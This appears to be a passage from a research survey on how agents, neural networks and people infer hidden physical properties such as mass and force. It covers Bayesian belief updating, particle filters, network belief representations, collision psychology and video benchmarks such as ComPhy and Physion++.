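A hidden mass or friction coefficient doesn't change while the agent watches, so the hidden-parameter model applies. *Learning What Matters* (2026) uses this model for robots that explore to estimate such quantities. The agent multiplies the probability of each possible value by how well that value predicted the latest motion, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does much the same with a set of neural networks, each a different model of the dynamics. The networks start with equal probability, and each one's probability rises or falls depending on how well it predicts what happens, as in the attractor table.

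If the hidden object moves, the agent must also update its belief to account for that movement. *Bayesian Filtering in Physical Systems via Test-time Trained Flow Matching* (2026) separates predicting where the system will be from correcting that prediction with the new observation. For example, a source might hop among three spots in a row, to which the agent gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.60 and 0.18. At each step the source stays put with probability 0.8. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring spot, choosing either side equally if it is in the middle. Before the next reading, the probability for the first spot is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.24, and the other two become about 0.56 and 0.20. With no new readings, the belief drifts towards 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from any starting point, because old evidence about a moving source goes out of date, unlike evidence about a fixed mass.

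Many physical problems require beliefs about both physical constants and where things are now, as when an unseen ball of unknown mass drifts across the table. The planner in *EMPIRIC* stores the two kinds of belief separately.

### Particle filters

The sum in the update is easy to compute with three candidates, but usually impossible to compute exactly when positions, velocities and masses can take any value. A *particle filter* approximates the belief with a finite collection of weighted guesses, each a complete possible state. These guesses are called particles, but they are unrelated to the test particles on the table. The filter moves every guess forward according to *T*, multiplies its weight by *O* for the new observation, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, the filter resamples, copying heavy guesses and dropping light ones. With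 1,000 guesses spread evenly over the three fixed sources, resampling after the reading of 0.40 would leave about 217, 605 and 178 guesses for the three sources.

Resampling causes trouble when the hidden quantity is fixed. It copies existing values but never creates new ones, so after many rounds every guess may have the same slightly wrong mass. A common remedy is to change each copy by a small random amount. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) does this in a filter of 100 guesses that tracks a moving target.

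A particle filter still needs *T* and *O*. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote them as programs, starting from a task description and ten recorded runs that didn't reveal the hidden states. A particle filter scored each program by how well the resulting beliefs predicted the recorded observations, and the language model revised the code. The researchers also had to adjust programs that predicted one exact observation so that they gave other observations some probability. Otherwise, a single small mismatch would eliminate every guess. In grid worlds and simple games, the method performed about as well as one that had access to the hidden states during learning. However, the language model was told what kinds of things a state could contain, so it didn't have to come up with the idea of a hidden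 object itself.

### Recurrent networks trained for reward

Most reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, have no explicit belief. Many use a *recurrent network*, which carries a vector of numbers, its latent state, from one step to the next. The network computes each new latent state from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation. A belief update has the same inputs, as Lambrechts and colleagues point out, so training might make the latent state function as a belief without being programmed to.

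*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with an ideal reasoner on 14 families of tasks simple enough to compute the ideal answer. In ten, a network predicted random draws, such as tosses of a biased coin. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines. The bias or payout rates changed after every 20 steps, so the network had to infer them again each time. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal reasoner.

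To compare the networks' latent states with the ideal reasoner's beliefs, the researchers fitted one function that converted states into beliefs and another that did the reverse, then checked whether the converted states still produced the right outputs. Converting states into beliefs worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the networks retained irrelevant detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same belief about a coin but may leave a network in two different states, and no function can map one belief to both.

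Mikulik and colleagues also found that on the gambling tasks, the latent states of untrained networks often matched the ideal beliefs about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to map each history to a different latent state, and a flexible enough fitted function can then calculate the belief from that state. So recovering a belief from a network doesn't by itself show that the network computed it.

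Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of actions, and measured during training how many bits of information the latent state carried about the ideal belief. In a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start shows the agent which way to turn at the end of a 50-step corridor. A perfect record of the belief would take 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 collected the maximum reward. The agent in this maze is always certain of its state, so the result is mainly about memory. In another version, 30% of moves went in a random direction, which made the agent uncertain of its state, and the best agents had at least 4.5 bits.

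The experiment most relevant to hidden physical properties added variables that changed at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the networks held less and less information about these variables. By the same logic, an agent that doesn't need to know an object's mass to earn its reward may hold no information about it, even if an ideal observer could have inferred the mass from the same motion.

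Training a network to predict observations as well as collect reward seems to help it form beliefs closer to the ideal ones. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-way comparison from Mikulik and colleagues to six classes of task. Networks with the extra prediction training came closer to the ideal beliefs than networks trained on reward alone, even where both acted optimally. In tasks where an agent had to seek out information first, only the networks trained to predict learned the best behaviour. In one such task, one machine gives little reward but reveals which of ten others gives the most.

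In a harder setting, the belief can be largely absent. *SkyNet* (2026) studied networks that play a card game with face-down cards. A linear readout from the standard network predicted the total value of the hidden cards no better than always guessing the average. Extra training on beliefs produced only modest signs of one.

### Transformers trained to predict

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, builds a vector of numbers at each position by looking back over the whole sequence, rather than passing a single latent state from step to step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. For a process with three hidden states, every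 belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form an intricate fractal. A linear readout from the network's 64-number vectors reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the readout put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next symbol also kept information that it would need only for later symbols. They used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An ideal reasoner observing this process can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. If the network held only that prediction, it would represent those beliefs alike. Instead, the distances between its internal representations closely followed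 the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31).

In 2025, several groups studied how networks do this and how accurately. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the network's attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, carries out a restricted form of Bayesian updating in parallel instead of one step at a time. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* reports that the geometry of beliefs appears regardless of the network's architecture. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched the ideal reasoner's level of uncertainty to within 0.000075 bits on sequences as long as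 those in its training. That comparison covers only how uncertain the network was and doesn't show that it favoured the right states.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) also altered the beliefs to test whether the networks used them. They trained transformers on two hidden processes that influence each other, and recovered a separate belief about each with R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the network's belief about one process with a belief from another sequence, the resulting shift in predictions closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the ideal answer. This kind of editing didn't work well for some other processes.

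Separate beliefs take less space, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already found for processes that don't interact. Ten possible masses and ten possible positions make 100 combinations, but two separate lists need only 20 entries. Separate lists don't always work in physics, though. In the attractor example, the first reading tied strength to distance, so separate lists would allow a source of strength 9 at position 1, which that reading had ruled out. Ehrlich and colleagues' theorem applies when the beliefs about the two processes start out independent and each process affects the other only through symbols the observer can see.

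In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models instead of purpose-built networks. For each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, they gave every language model 20,000 generated letters, with no explanation or further training. Linear readouts recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process. Inserting a different belief moved a language model's predictions towards those implied by that belief, while inserting a random one did not produce the intended prediction.

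The models' predictions were less impressive than these readouts. The main model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, and the smallest model often did no better than one that uses a single letter. Balcells and colleagues had also chosen processes that language models predict well, and they haven't established whether the belief affects predictions beyond the next letter.

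None of these studies of network memory used a hidden object that pushes or pulls a visible one. The coins, gambling machines, card games and letter sequences are abstract. Lambrechts and colleagues used a maze and a mountain where a walker knows only its approximate altitude, which involve space but no forces. The cart task from Kuo and colleagues is the closest to physics. The agent must learn from noisy rewards which end of a track is the cart's goal, but it sets the cart's speed directly. These studies show that training can produce something like a belief state, but separate tests on physical scenes are needed to show whether it does so for masses and forces.

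### Giving the belief to the agent

Another approach is to compute the belief with a particle filter and feed it to the agent. Gupta and colleagues did this on eight tasks, using the same filter and learning algorithm throughout and varying only how they converted the filter's guesses into numbers for the network. Three of the tasks use a physics simulator. A four-legged robot must find and tag a moving target that it can see only at close range. When the robot doesn't see the target, the filter cuts the weight of every guess within visual range to a tenth, so an empty view also counts as evidence. The simulated physics is that of the robot's body, though, and the target exerts no force on anything.

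In the basic version, agents that received the whole set of guesses through a learned encoder tagged the target in 85% of episodes with Deep Sets and 87% with Set Transformer. Agents that received only the average and spread of the guesses tagged it in 55% of episodes, and agents that saw the last eight raw observations did so in 2%. In another version, the researchers arranged the possible hiding places so that two different situations had the same average and spread. Agents given only those two statistics succeeded in 29% of episodes, while agents succeeded in 70–75% with most of the richer encodings.

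An agent may fail to choose the best action even when its belief contains the answer. In one abstract task, five survivors carry radio beacons, and the agent must go to the one that transmits least often, which appears in the belief as the cluster with the fewest guesses. No encoder trained on reward alone succeeded more than 21% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a survivor at random. After pretraining to locate the correct cluster, the Set Transformer reached 88%. The belief is sufficient because the best action can be calculated from it, but reward alone may not teach an agent the calculation. An agent's failure therefore doesn't prove that it lacked the belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a related mismatch in language models.

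Pretraining can also hurt performance. In a version of the ant task with a shorter range of vision, Deep Sets trained on reward alone succeeded in 59% of episodes. When the researchers first trained it to predict the target's position and then froze it, the success rate fell to 30%. Gupta and colleagues attribute such losses to replacing an uncertain belief with a single estimate, which leaves out the other places where the ant should look.

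## How people infer mass, force and unseen causes

A collision between two objects is about the simplest event that reveals mass. Psychologists have used collisions since the 1970s to study how people infer hidden properties. People often identify the heavier object correctly, but their mistakes follow a pattern, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret it.

### Perceiving mass directly

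The psychologist Sverker Runeson started from the mass ratio that, as in the earlier collision example, the velocities determine. If objects A and B have velocities *u*A and *u*B before the collision and *v*A and *v*B after it, the ratio is

*m*A / *m*B = (*v*B − *u*B) / (*u*A − *v*A)

Runeson argued that people perceive this ratio directly, without inferring or calculating it. He named the theory *kinematic specification of dynamics* because the motion (kinematics) specifies the masses and forces (dynamics).

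Hecht (2000) objects that direct perception is too vague to test, but it does make one testable prediction. The formula doesn't include the objects' bounciness, so bounciness shouldn't affect judgments of mass. James Todd and William Warren tested this in 1982 and found that people were less accurate when the objects bounced less. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, found the same result with 20 people who watched pairs of white squares collide on a screen and pressed a key to choose the heavier one.

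Todd and Warren found a larger error when B was at rest until A hit it. People tended to judge A heavier even when it was lighter, which psychologists call the *motor object bias*. Suppose A arrives at 4 metres per second, B has one and a half times A's mass, and the two separate at half the speed at which they met. A slows to 0.4 metres per second and B moves off at 2.4. Runeson's formula correctly gives A's mass as 2.4/3.6, or two-thirds, of B's. When Sanborn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 people, the objects in collisions this bouncy seemed equally heavy when A had only 0.59 of B's mass, so at two-thirds most people would wrongly choose A as the heavier. The ratio at which the objects seemed equally heavy was 0.91 for perfectly bouncy collisions, too close to 1 to show a reliable bias, and 0.27 for the least bouncy ones.

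Training greatly reduces the bias, so defenders of Runeson could argue that the motion contains the information and untrained people haven't yet learned to use it. But they would then have to give up the claim that people perceive the mass ratio whenever the motion specifies it.

### Rules of thumb

Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, proposed that people use two rules instead of combining the velocities as the formula requires: the ball that leaves faster is lighter, and a ball that bounces backwards is lighter than the one it hit. In the example above, B leaves six times as fast as A, so the speed rule wrongly makes B the lighter ball, and most people would make the same mistake. If A instead rebounds from a ball three times its mass and both leave at the same speed, the speed rule gives no answer, but the ricochet rule correctly makes A the lighter ball.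 When both rules apply, people follow the more noticeable feature. In pilot tests, a ricochet was so striking that viewers tended to ignore the speeds.

Earlier results seemed to support Runeson, but Gilden and Proffitt argued that those experiments covered too narrow a range of collisions. Their own experiments used glancing collisions, in which a moving ball strikes a stationary one off-centre and both drift sideways afterwards. Neither ball had any sideways momentum before the impact, so their sideways momenta must cancel after it. A ball that drifts sideways half as fast as the other is therefore twice as heavy, and a viewer can work this out without remembering anything from before the impact. People instead treated the angle of each path and the speed along it as separate facts, and ranked differences in mass by how noticeable those features were.

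Gilden and Proffitt's broader theory is that people judge motion well only when a single quantity determines the answer. For example, all wheels fall the same way when dropped, and most people know roughly how things fall. A wheel rolling down a ramp goes more slowly if its mass is concentrated at the rim, but people generally think this makes no difference. Even bicycle racers and physics professors have poor intuitions about rolling wheels, though the professors can work out the answer with equations if given time.

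### Correct physics with uncertain velocities

Sanborn and colleagues argued that people could make the same errors without using rules of thumb. In their "noisy Newton" account, people apply the correct law of collisions but see the velocities imperfectly, so they use Bayes' rule to combine what they see with what they expect.

The argument is easiest to follow using sums of velocities, with motion to the left counted as negative. Rearranging Runeson's formula shows that A is heavier than B whenever the final velocities add up to more than the initial ones. The difference between the two sums is

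(*v*A + *v*B) − (*u*A + *u*B) = (1 + *e*) × (*u*A − *u*B) × (*m*A − *m*B)/(*m*A + *m*B)

where *e* measures bounciness, as the speed at which the objects separate divided by the speed at which they met. If A is twice as heavy as B and they meet at 6.35 centimetres per second, the sums differ by 4.0 centimetres per second when *e* is 0.9, but by only 2.3 when *e* is 0.1. The same error in seeing the velocities is therefore more likely to produce a wrong answer when the objects bounce less, as Todd and Warren found.

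To explain the motor object bias, Sanborn and colleagues considered a perfectly bouncy collision between two objects of equal mass, A and B. A arrives at 3.18 centimetres per second and stops, and B leaves at the same speed. The figures below come from a simplified calculation that uses their settings but treats the two sums separately.

1. Both sums are 3.18, so a viewer with perfect sight would judge the masses equal.
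2. A real viewer is unsure of each sum, by about 1.2 centimetres per second, and expects objects to move slowly. The viewer therefore shifts both estimates towards zero.
3. The viewer has a firmer expectation about the initial sum. Before seeing the collision, the viewer expects it to be near zero with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The final sum equals the initial sum plus the difference in the equation above, which could be positive or negative because the masses are unknown. Its standard deviation is therefore larger, about 3.8.
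4. The firmer expectation has more effect. The estimate of the initial sum falls to about 2.70, while that of the final sum falls only to about 2.89.
5. The final sum now seems larger than the initial one, so the viewer judges A to be heavier.

A viewer can thus get the wrong answer using correct physics and reasonable expectations. The noisy Newton account also fitted people's answers better than the rules of thumb did. Its misfit score was slightly lower in the experiment on bounciness (696 against 716, where lower is better) and much lower in the one on the motor object bias (1,003 against 1,258). Direct perception fitted worst in both, at 999 and 1,462. In the least bouncy collisions, people became more likely to choose A when its mass increased, a trend that the rules of thumb can't produce.

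Noisy Newton also applies to judgments of cause, which the rules of thumb don't cover. Sanborn and colleagues showed people films of one block approaching another and asked whether the first block made the second move or the second moved by itself. With its earlier settings for velocity and three new ones for gaps, delays and the decision threshold, the model matched 73% of answers. Predicting each answer from other people's answers to similar films was no more accurate.

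Hiding part of the collision can help separate the theories. Runeson and Dankert Vedeler found a stronger motor object bias when viewers couldn't see the objects approach. Noisy Newton predicts this, because viewers who can't see the initial velocities rely more on their expectation that those velocities are low. But Gilden and Proffitt (1994), in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, argued that their two rules explained the same data. Hiding A after the impact is a clearer test, because viewers can't see a ricochet or compare the final speeds, so anyone using the rules would have to guess. People still choose the heavier object 62–68% of the time. That counts against these two rules, but not against every shortcut, since a weighted sum of the visible velocities also reproduces the main results.

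The evidence also does not show that people know Newton's laws in any form. Sanborn and colleagues replaced the laws in their model with 50 remembered collisions in which one object was obviously much heavier than the other. The revised model judged new collisions by their similarity to the remembered ones and gave nearly the same answers as the original. A person or a network could therefore match the noisy Newton model's answers by comparing examples, without representing a law of motion.

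Judgments of force fit the theory poorly. Colliding objects push on each other equally hard, but people tend to say that the moving object exerts a force and the stationary one only resists. Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2016), in *Towards a Pre-Newtonian Intuitive Physics of Object Collisions*, argue that uncertainty about velocities can't explain this, because in Newtonian physics the two forces are equal whatever the velocities are. They propose that people reason with a pre-Newtonian idea of force. Sanborn and colleagues accept that force appears to be an exception, although people may mean something different by the word than physicists do.

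### Block towers and mental simulation

Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation*, tested whether people can infer which blocks in a tower are heavy, a problem that no short formula solves. Each tower had ten blocks of equal size, five of one colour and five of another, and one colour was ten times as heavy as the other. The researchers picked 20 towers that would fall if one colour was heavy and stand if the other was. Participants watched a video in which the camera circled the tower, saw whether it fell, and chose the heavy colour.

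In the first experiment the colours changed with every tower, so participants could base each answer on only one event. They were right 81.9% of the time. In two further experiments the same colour stayed heavy throughout, and average accuracy was 85.6% and 87.1%.

Hamrick and colleagues explain these results by *mental simulation*. People imagine, with some random error, what the tower would do if one colour were heavy and what it would do if the other were, then compare the results with what happened. Suppose a tower falls in 80% of imagined runs if green is heavy and in 20% if purple is. When it falls, a viewer who initially thought the two equally likely should put the probability that green is heavy at 0.80. A second tower, for which the figures are 70% and 40%, also falls. A viewer who remembers the first tower now puts the probability at 0.88, while one who starts afresh puts it at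 0.64. Simulated viewers that started afresh matched people's answers better in the first experiment, as expected, because nothing learned from one pair of colours applied to the next. Simulated viewers that remembered earlier towers matched better in the third experiment, when the comparison used only each participant's first answer.

The simulated viewer's beliefs correlated at 0.93 with the share of people choosing each colour. Much of this agreement comes from both usually being right. Across towers, people's accuracy correlated with the simulated viewer's at only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. The correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the program's simulations with participants' own predictions of whether each tower would fall. People disagreed enough among themselves that even one half of the group's accuracy correlated at only 0.69 with the other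 half's. These results are good evidence that people use the same knowledge to predict what a tower will do and to infer its masses, but the evidence that this knowledge works like the researchers' simulator is weaker.

Ullman (2017) compares the proposed mental simulator to a video-game engine, which uses shortcuts to approximate Newtonian physics in real time. These shortcuts might explain physical illusions. *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* supports simulation with a different task. People predicted where a moving object would go after it passed out of sight and bounced. Simple rules could not account for their answers, but a model whose uncertainty grew as the motion unfolded could. People's expectations about where the object would end up also biased their answers.

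The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus on whether people mentally simulate physical events or rely on visible features and rules of thumb. People fail at some problems that an accurate simulator should solve easily. For example, they often draw the wrong path for a pendulum's weight after its string breaks. Hamrick and colleagues reply that people are quite accurate when they place a bucket to catch the weight, so drawing may call on a different kind of knowledge. This is plausible, but it weakens the simulation theory unless someone can say in advance which tasks will engage the simulator, because a supporter could otherwise attribute every success to simulation and every failure to something else.

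### Moving discs that people can grab

The tower experiments tested only mass, but discs sliding on a flat surface can also attract or repel one another. A disc that barely changes course may be heavy, or the force on it may be weak, and a viewer has to work out which. People who watch short films of simulated discs that follow unfamiliar laws can generally infer those laws, and their answers broadly match those of a Bayesian model that evaluates many possible combinations of masses and forces.

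In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) let people grab and move the discs. In two experiments, participants had to identify either the discs' masses or the forces between them. The researchers calculated how much each stretch of motion revealed about each property, using a measure related to expected information gain, which a later section explains. Participants who could move the discs produced motion that was informative about the property they had to identify. For example, someone asked about forces might hold two discs close together and let go, while someone asked about mass might throw one disc at another.

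These active learners judged the properties more accurately than passive participants, who watched the discs move undisturbed. Bramley and colleagues found that in some conditions active learners also did better than *yoked* participants, who watched replays of an active learner's session. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Natural science* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2016), yoked participants were no more accurate overall than passive ones, although they did better when they watched a more skilful learner.

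Yoked participants saw the same motion as the active learners, so the extra information from well-chosen pushes can't explain why the active learners did better. A likely reason is that active learners know what each action is meant to test and watch for the result, while a person watching a replay has to guess the purpose and may be looking at a different disc.

### Causes that nobody sees

In all of these experiments, the objects were visible for at least part of the event, and only their properties or some of their motion were hidden. Infants provide some of the clearest evidence that people infer causes they have never seen. *Secret Agents* (Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey, 2005) tested infants aged 10 and 12 months. The infants expected a human hand, rather than another inanimate object, to be the main cause of an inanimate object's motion, and they could infer a hidden agent without seeing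 any part of it.

*Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) summarises an experiment in which an inanimate object flies out from behind a screen. Infants then expect to find a hand behind the screen, but not another inanimate object. They don't expect a hand if the flying object has fur, eyes and legs, since it could have launched itself. *Secret Agents* reports that infants also didn't infer a hidden agent when they had already seen that the object could move by itself. So infants infer a hidden cause when the visible object couldn't have moved that way by itself, rather than whenever a movement is surprising. Le Verrier similarly inferred an unseen planet from Uranus's unexplained motion.

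Nobody told the infants that something was hidden, so this experiment is closer to the unannounced version of the task than most experiments with adults. But the screen was an obvious hiding place, and the infants only had to identify the kind of cause, not its exact position or strength.

Adults also infer unseen surfaces from how other people move. Little and Firestone (2021), in *Physically Implied Surfaces*, showed 360 adults videos in which an actor seemed to walk into an invisible wall or step onto an invisible box. A line then appeared where the surface would have been, and viewers had to report quickly whether it was vertical or horizontal. They responded faster when the line matched the surface implied by the actor's movement, although the task didn't require them to think about that surface. This suggests that people infer the surface automatically. Walls and boxes are familiar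 and act by contact, so the study doesn't show whether people could also infer an unseen source that pulls from a distance.

### What makes a human baseline fair

Researchers often compare machines with people on physical reasoning tests, but the comparison is fair only if both have the same information. People judging collisions have to estimate velocities by eye, while a program that receives exact coordinates can apply Runeson's formula without error. A higher score for the program may therefore reflect better input rather than better reasoning. Giving the program the same video, or adding errors as large as people's to its coordinates, would remove that advantage. Similarly, researchers should compare an agent that can push objects with people who can also push them, since active learners in the disc experiments did better than passive ones.

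Practice also makes a difference. In the tower experiments, participants first judged ten towers knowing which colour was heavy, and saw whether each one fell. In Sanborn and colleagues' collision experiments, people saw one example of each type and received no feedback. Training reduces the motor object bias, so comparing untrained people with a network that has seen millions of collisions measures practice as well as ability.

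*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* argues that people can appear accurate or error-prone depending on the task, even when the physics is the same. Hamrick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to say which of two glasses would need to tip further before the water reached the rim. They were overwhelmingly wrong, but when they tilted an empty glass and imagined the water, they chose the right angle. A researcher who used only the spoken answers would conclude that people don't understand the problem and set the human baseline for a machine too low.

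Average scores depend on which participants are included. Hamrick and colleagues excluded 19 of the 100 new participants in their first experiment for misjudging at least one of six easy towers at the end. They intended this as a check on attention, but it may also have removed people who paid attention and were bad at judging towers, which would raise the average. Individual scores among the rest ranged from 45% to 100%. A human baseline can be the average person's score, the best person's score or the score of a majority vote, and these may differ widely. For example, if 21 people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote will be right more than 99% of the time.

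Human scores also need to be judged against how much information each video gives. In the first tower experiment, people did not do statistically better than chance on 9 of the 40 videos, and the researchers suspect that some of these videos gave little information about mass. A program that fails on those 9 videos but does well on the others resembles people more than a program with the same average score that fails on easy towers. Human scores on *Physion++*, a video test of hidden properties, should also be compared video by video. None of these experiments provides a human score for a task in which an unannounced source in an apparently empty part of a table pulls on visible balls, so researchers would have to test people on that task before claiming that a machine does better or worse.

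## Hidden mass and charge in tests made from video

In the tower experiments, people saw a tower fall or stand and worked out which colour of block was heavy. Video tests require a similar inference from machines. The system first watches objects interact, either in separate reference clips or in the opening part of a single video, and can't push anything or ask for another clip. It must then use a property that only the objects' interactions reveal to make a prediction or answer a question about a new scene with the same objects.

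Designers of these tests have to block *shortcuts*, regularities that let a system answer correctly without inferring the hidden property. For instance, if every red sphere were heavy, a network could learn to judge a sphere's mass from its colour. The layout of a scene or the wording of a question can also reveal the answer.

### ComPhy

Each set in ComPhy has a five-second target video and four two-second reference clips. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe how they made the sets in *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos*, an undated extension of the 2022 paper. A physics engine (a program that simulates the motion of solid objects) gives light objects a mass of 1 and heavy ones a mass of 5. The researchers added a force between charged objects that weakens with the square of the distance. Each reference clip shows two or three objects from the target video with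 new starting positions and velocities, and contains at least one collision, attraction or repulsion. If a question compares the masses or charges of two objects, those two must interact in at least one of the set's videos, because otherwise the videos might not contain enough information to answer it.

About 42% of the roughly 100,000 questions are factual, such as whether the blue sphere is heavier than the grey cube. Typical charge questions ask whether two objects have the same or opposite charges. They don't ask which one is positive, something motion can't reveal. Another 8% are predictive and ask what will happen in the two seconds after the video ends. The other half are counterfactual and ask what would have happened if, for example, the purple object had been heavier.

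| Percentage of questions correct | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.7 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Network that reads only the question | 39.0 | 28.7 | 12.5 |
| MAC, target video only | 68.6 | 32.2 | 16.0 |
| ALOE, with reference clips | 57.7 | 37.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4V, target video only | 42.2 | 47.1 | 8.9 |
| CPL, ComPhy's own model | 80.5 | 56.4 | 29.1 |
| PCR, its successor | 76.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
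| People | 90.6 | 75.9 | 52.9 |

Most of these figures date from 2022. The extended paper added PCR and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. MAC and ALOE are general networks for answering questions about images and video. The human scores come from 14 people, who each answered 25 questions after a warm-up.

Predictive and counterfactual questions each list several possible events, and a system must judge all of them correctly to score. Scores on these questions therefore understate how accurately people judge individual events. People judged 80% of the counterfactual events correctly, but at that rate they would get three independent judgments all right only 51% of the time.

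The network that read only the questions did better than random guessing, so the questions contain some clues to the answers. One possible source is the researchers' simplifying rule that a scene has at most one heavy object and either two charged objects or none. A system that has found the heavy object can therefore infer that all the others are light.

Adding the reference clips made little difference to the general networks. ALOE gained at most 3.4 percentage points on any type of question, and MAC's factual score fell from 68.6% to 65.8%. MAC's fairly high factual score is therefore weak evidence that it can infer hidden properties, since many factual questions also depend on visible features and events. GPT-4V's low scores are also weak evidence about this ability, because Chen and colleagues gave it only frames from the target video, without the reference clips meant to reveal the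 properties.

They also filmed real objects, with magnets in place of charges, and wrote 1,068 questions about them. On the factual questions, PCR scored 63.5%, the question-only network 50.6% and GPT-4o-mini (a 2024 model) 42.6%. People scored 90.0%. Because the question-only network got about half of the factual questions right without seeing the videos, a score of 60% on the real videos is much less impressive than the same score on the simulated ones.

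### Learning the properties with and without labels

CPL and PCR both treat a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each pair. They detect and track the objects, then feed their paths into a graph network, which passes information along the edges. The network labels each node heavy or light, and each edge same-charge, opposite-charge or neither. Each reference clip shows only some of the objects, so CPL and PCR match objects across clips by colour, shape and material, and merge the partial graphs.

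A second graph network predicts each object's next position from its recent positions, its mass and its charge relations, and repeats this step to extend the scene. For a counterfactual question, the program changes the relevant label, for example from light to heavy, and reruns the scene from its first three frames. With a predictor that ignored mass and charge, CPL's counterfactual score fell from 29.1% to 16.6%, while its predictive score fell only from 56.4% to 50.8%. Counterfactual questions therefore test the hidden property better, because a model can often answer a predictive question by continuing the motion already on screen.

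CPL needs the true mass and charge of every object during training. PCR learns from questions and answers instead, but the questions contain hints about these properties. For example, a question about what would happen if the purple object were heavier implies that it is light now, and PCR uses such implications as extra training data. Without these hints, its accuracy at identifying charge relations fell from 68.1% to 44.8%, almost the same as when it trained without reference clips (45.0%). PCR therefore needed both the motion and the hints to learn about charge.

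In *Intrinsic Physical Concepts Discovery with Object-Centric Predictive Models*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to build a system that learns mass and charge from video alone, without being given the true values. The system, PHYCINE, describes each object with 16 numbers: 12 for visible features such as colour and position, two for velocity, one for mass and one for charge.

1. It starts with arbitrary guesses for all the numbers.
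2. It predicts how the objects will move, using two built-in kinds of force. A collision force depends on the objects' velocities and mass numbers, and a force at a distance is proportional to the product of their charge numbers.
3. It draws the predicted frames and compares them with the real ones.
4. It adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, while keeping each object's mass and charge constant throughout the clip.

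The mass number can reduce the error only by helping to predict how objects respond to collisions, so training pushes it to behave like mass. Reversing the sign of every charge number changes nothing, as in real physics.

To check what PHYCINE's mass and charge numbers represented, Tang and colleagues edited them in a scene where two spheres repelled each other. Reversing one sphere's charge number made the spheres attract and collide. Lowering a cube's mass number made the cube's velocity change more in a collision. These edits show that the numbers affect motion in the expected way, but five altered versions of one scene can't establish how accurately PHYCINE estimates mass in general.

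The benefit on ComPhy was modest. A version of ALOE that received PHYCINE's numbers answered 59.1% of factual and 25.2% of counterfactual questions, compared with 54.4% and 20.9% when it received only visible features. The claim that PHYCINE learns without labels also needs a qualification, because the researchers had to know the hidden properties to sort the training videos. They trained it first on scenes with equal masses and no charges, then added unequal masses, and finally added charges. Without this staged training, the counterfactual score was 22.8%, so the sorting accounts for about half of the gain on those questions.

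### Physion++

Tung, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Physion++*, put the evidence and the question in one video and extended the hidden properties to mass, friction, elasticity and deformability. There are nine scenarios. The mass scenes use dominoes, a jet of water or a rolling ball, while other scenes bounce an object off a wall, slide it down a ramp or drop it onto a hanging cloth. The question is always whether a red object will hit a yellow one after the video ends. The domino scenario works like this:

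1. A row of dominoes stands on the floor, and one has a different texture from the rest. The domino at one end falls and starts a chain of collisions. The way the textured domino takes part in the chain gives evidence about its mass.
2. A curtain slides across. Behind it, the simulator stands the dominoes up in a new arrangement and adds a mat.
3. The curtain opens. One domino flashes red and the mat flashes yellow.
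4. The dominoes start to move, and the video stops before the outcome. If the textured domino is light, it falls and passes the motion on, and the red domino lands on the mat. If it is too heavy to topple, the chain stops there.

The test videos come in pairs that look identical in the first frame of the new scene but have different outcomes. To make a pair, the researchers fixed the layout and tried up to five values of the hidden property, looking for one that produced a hit and one that produced a miss. They dropped layouts for which the outcome never changed. A system that relies only on the layout will give both videos the same answer and get exactly one right.

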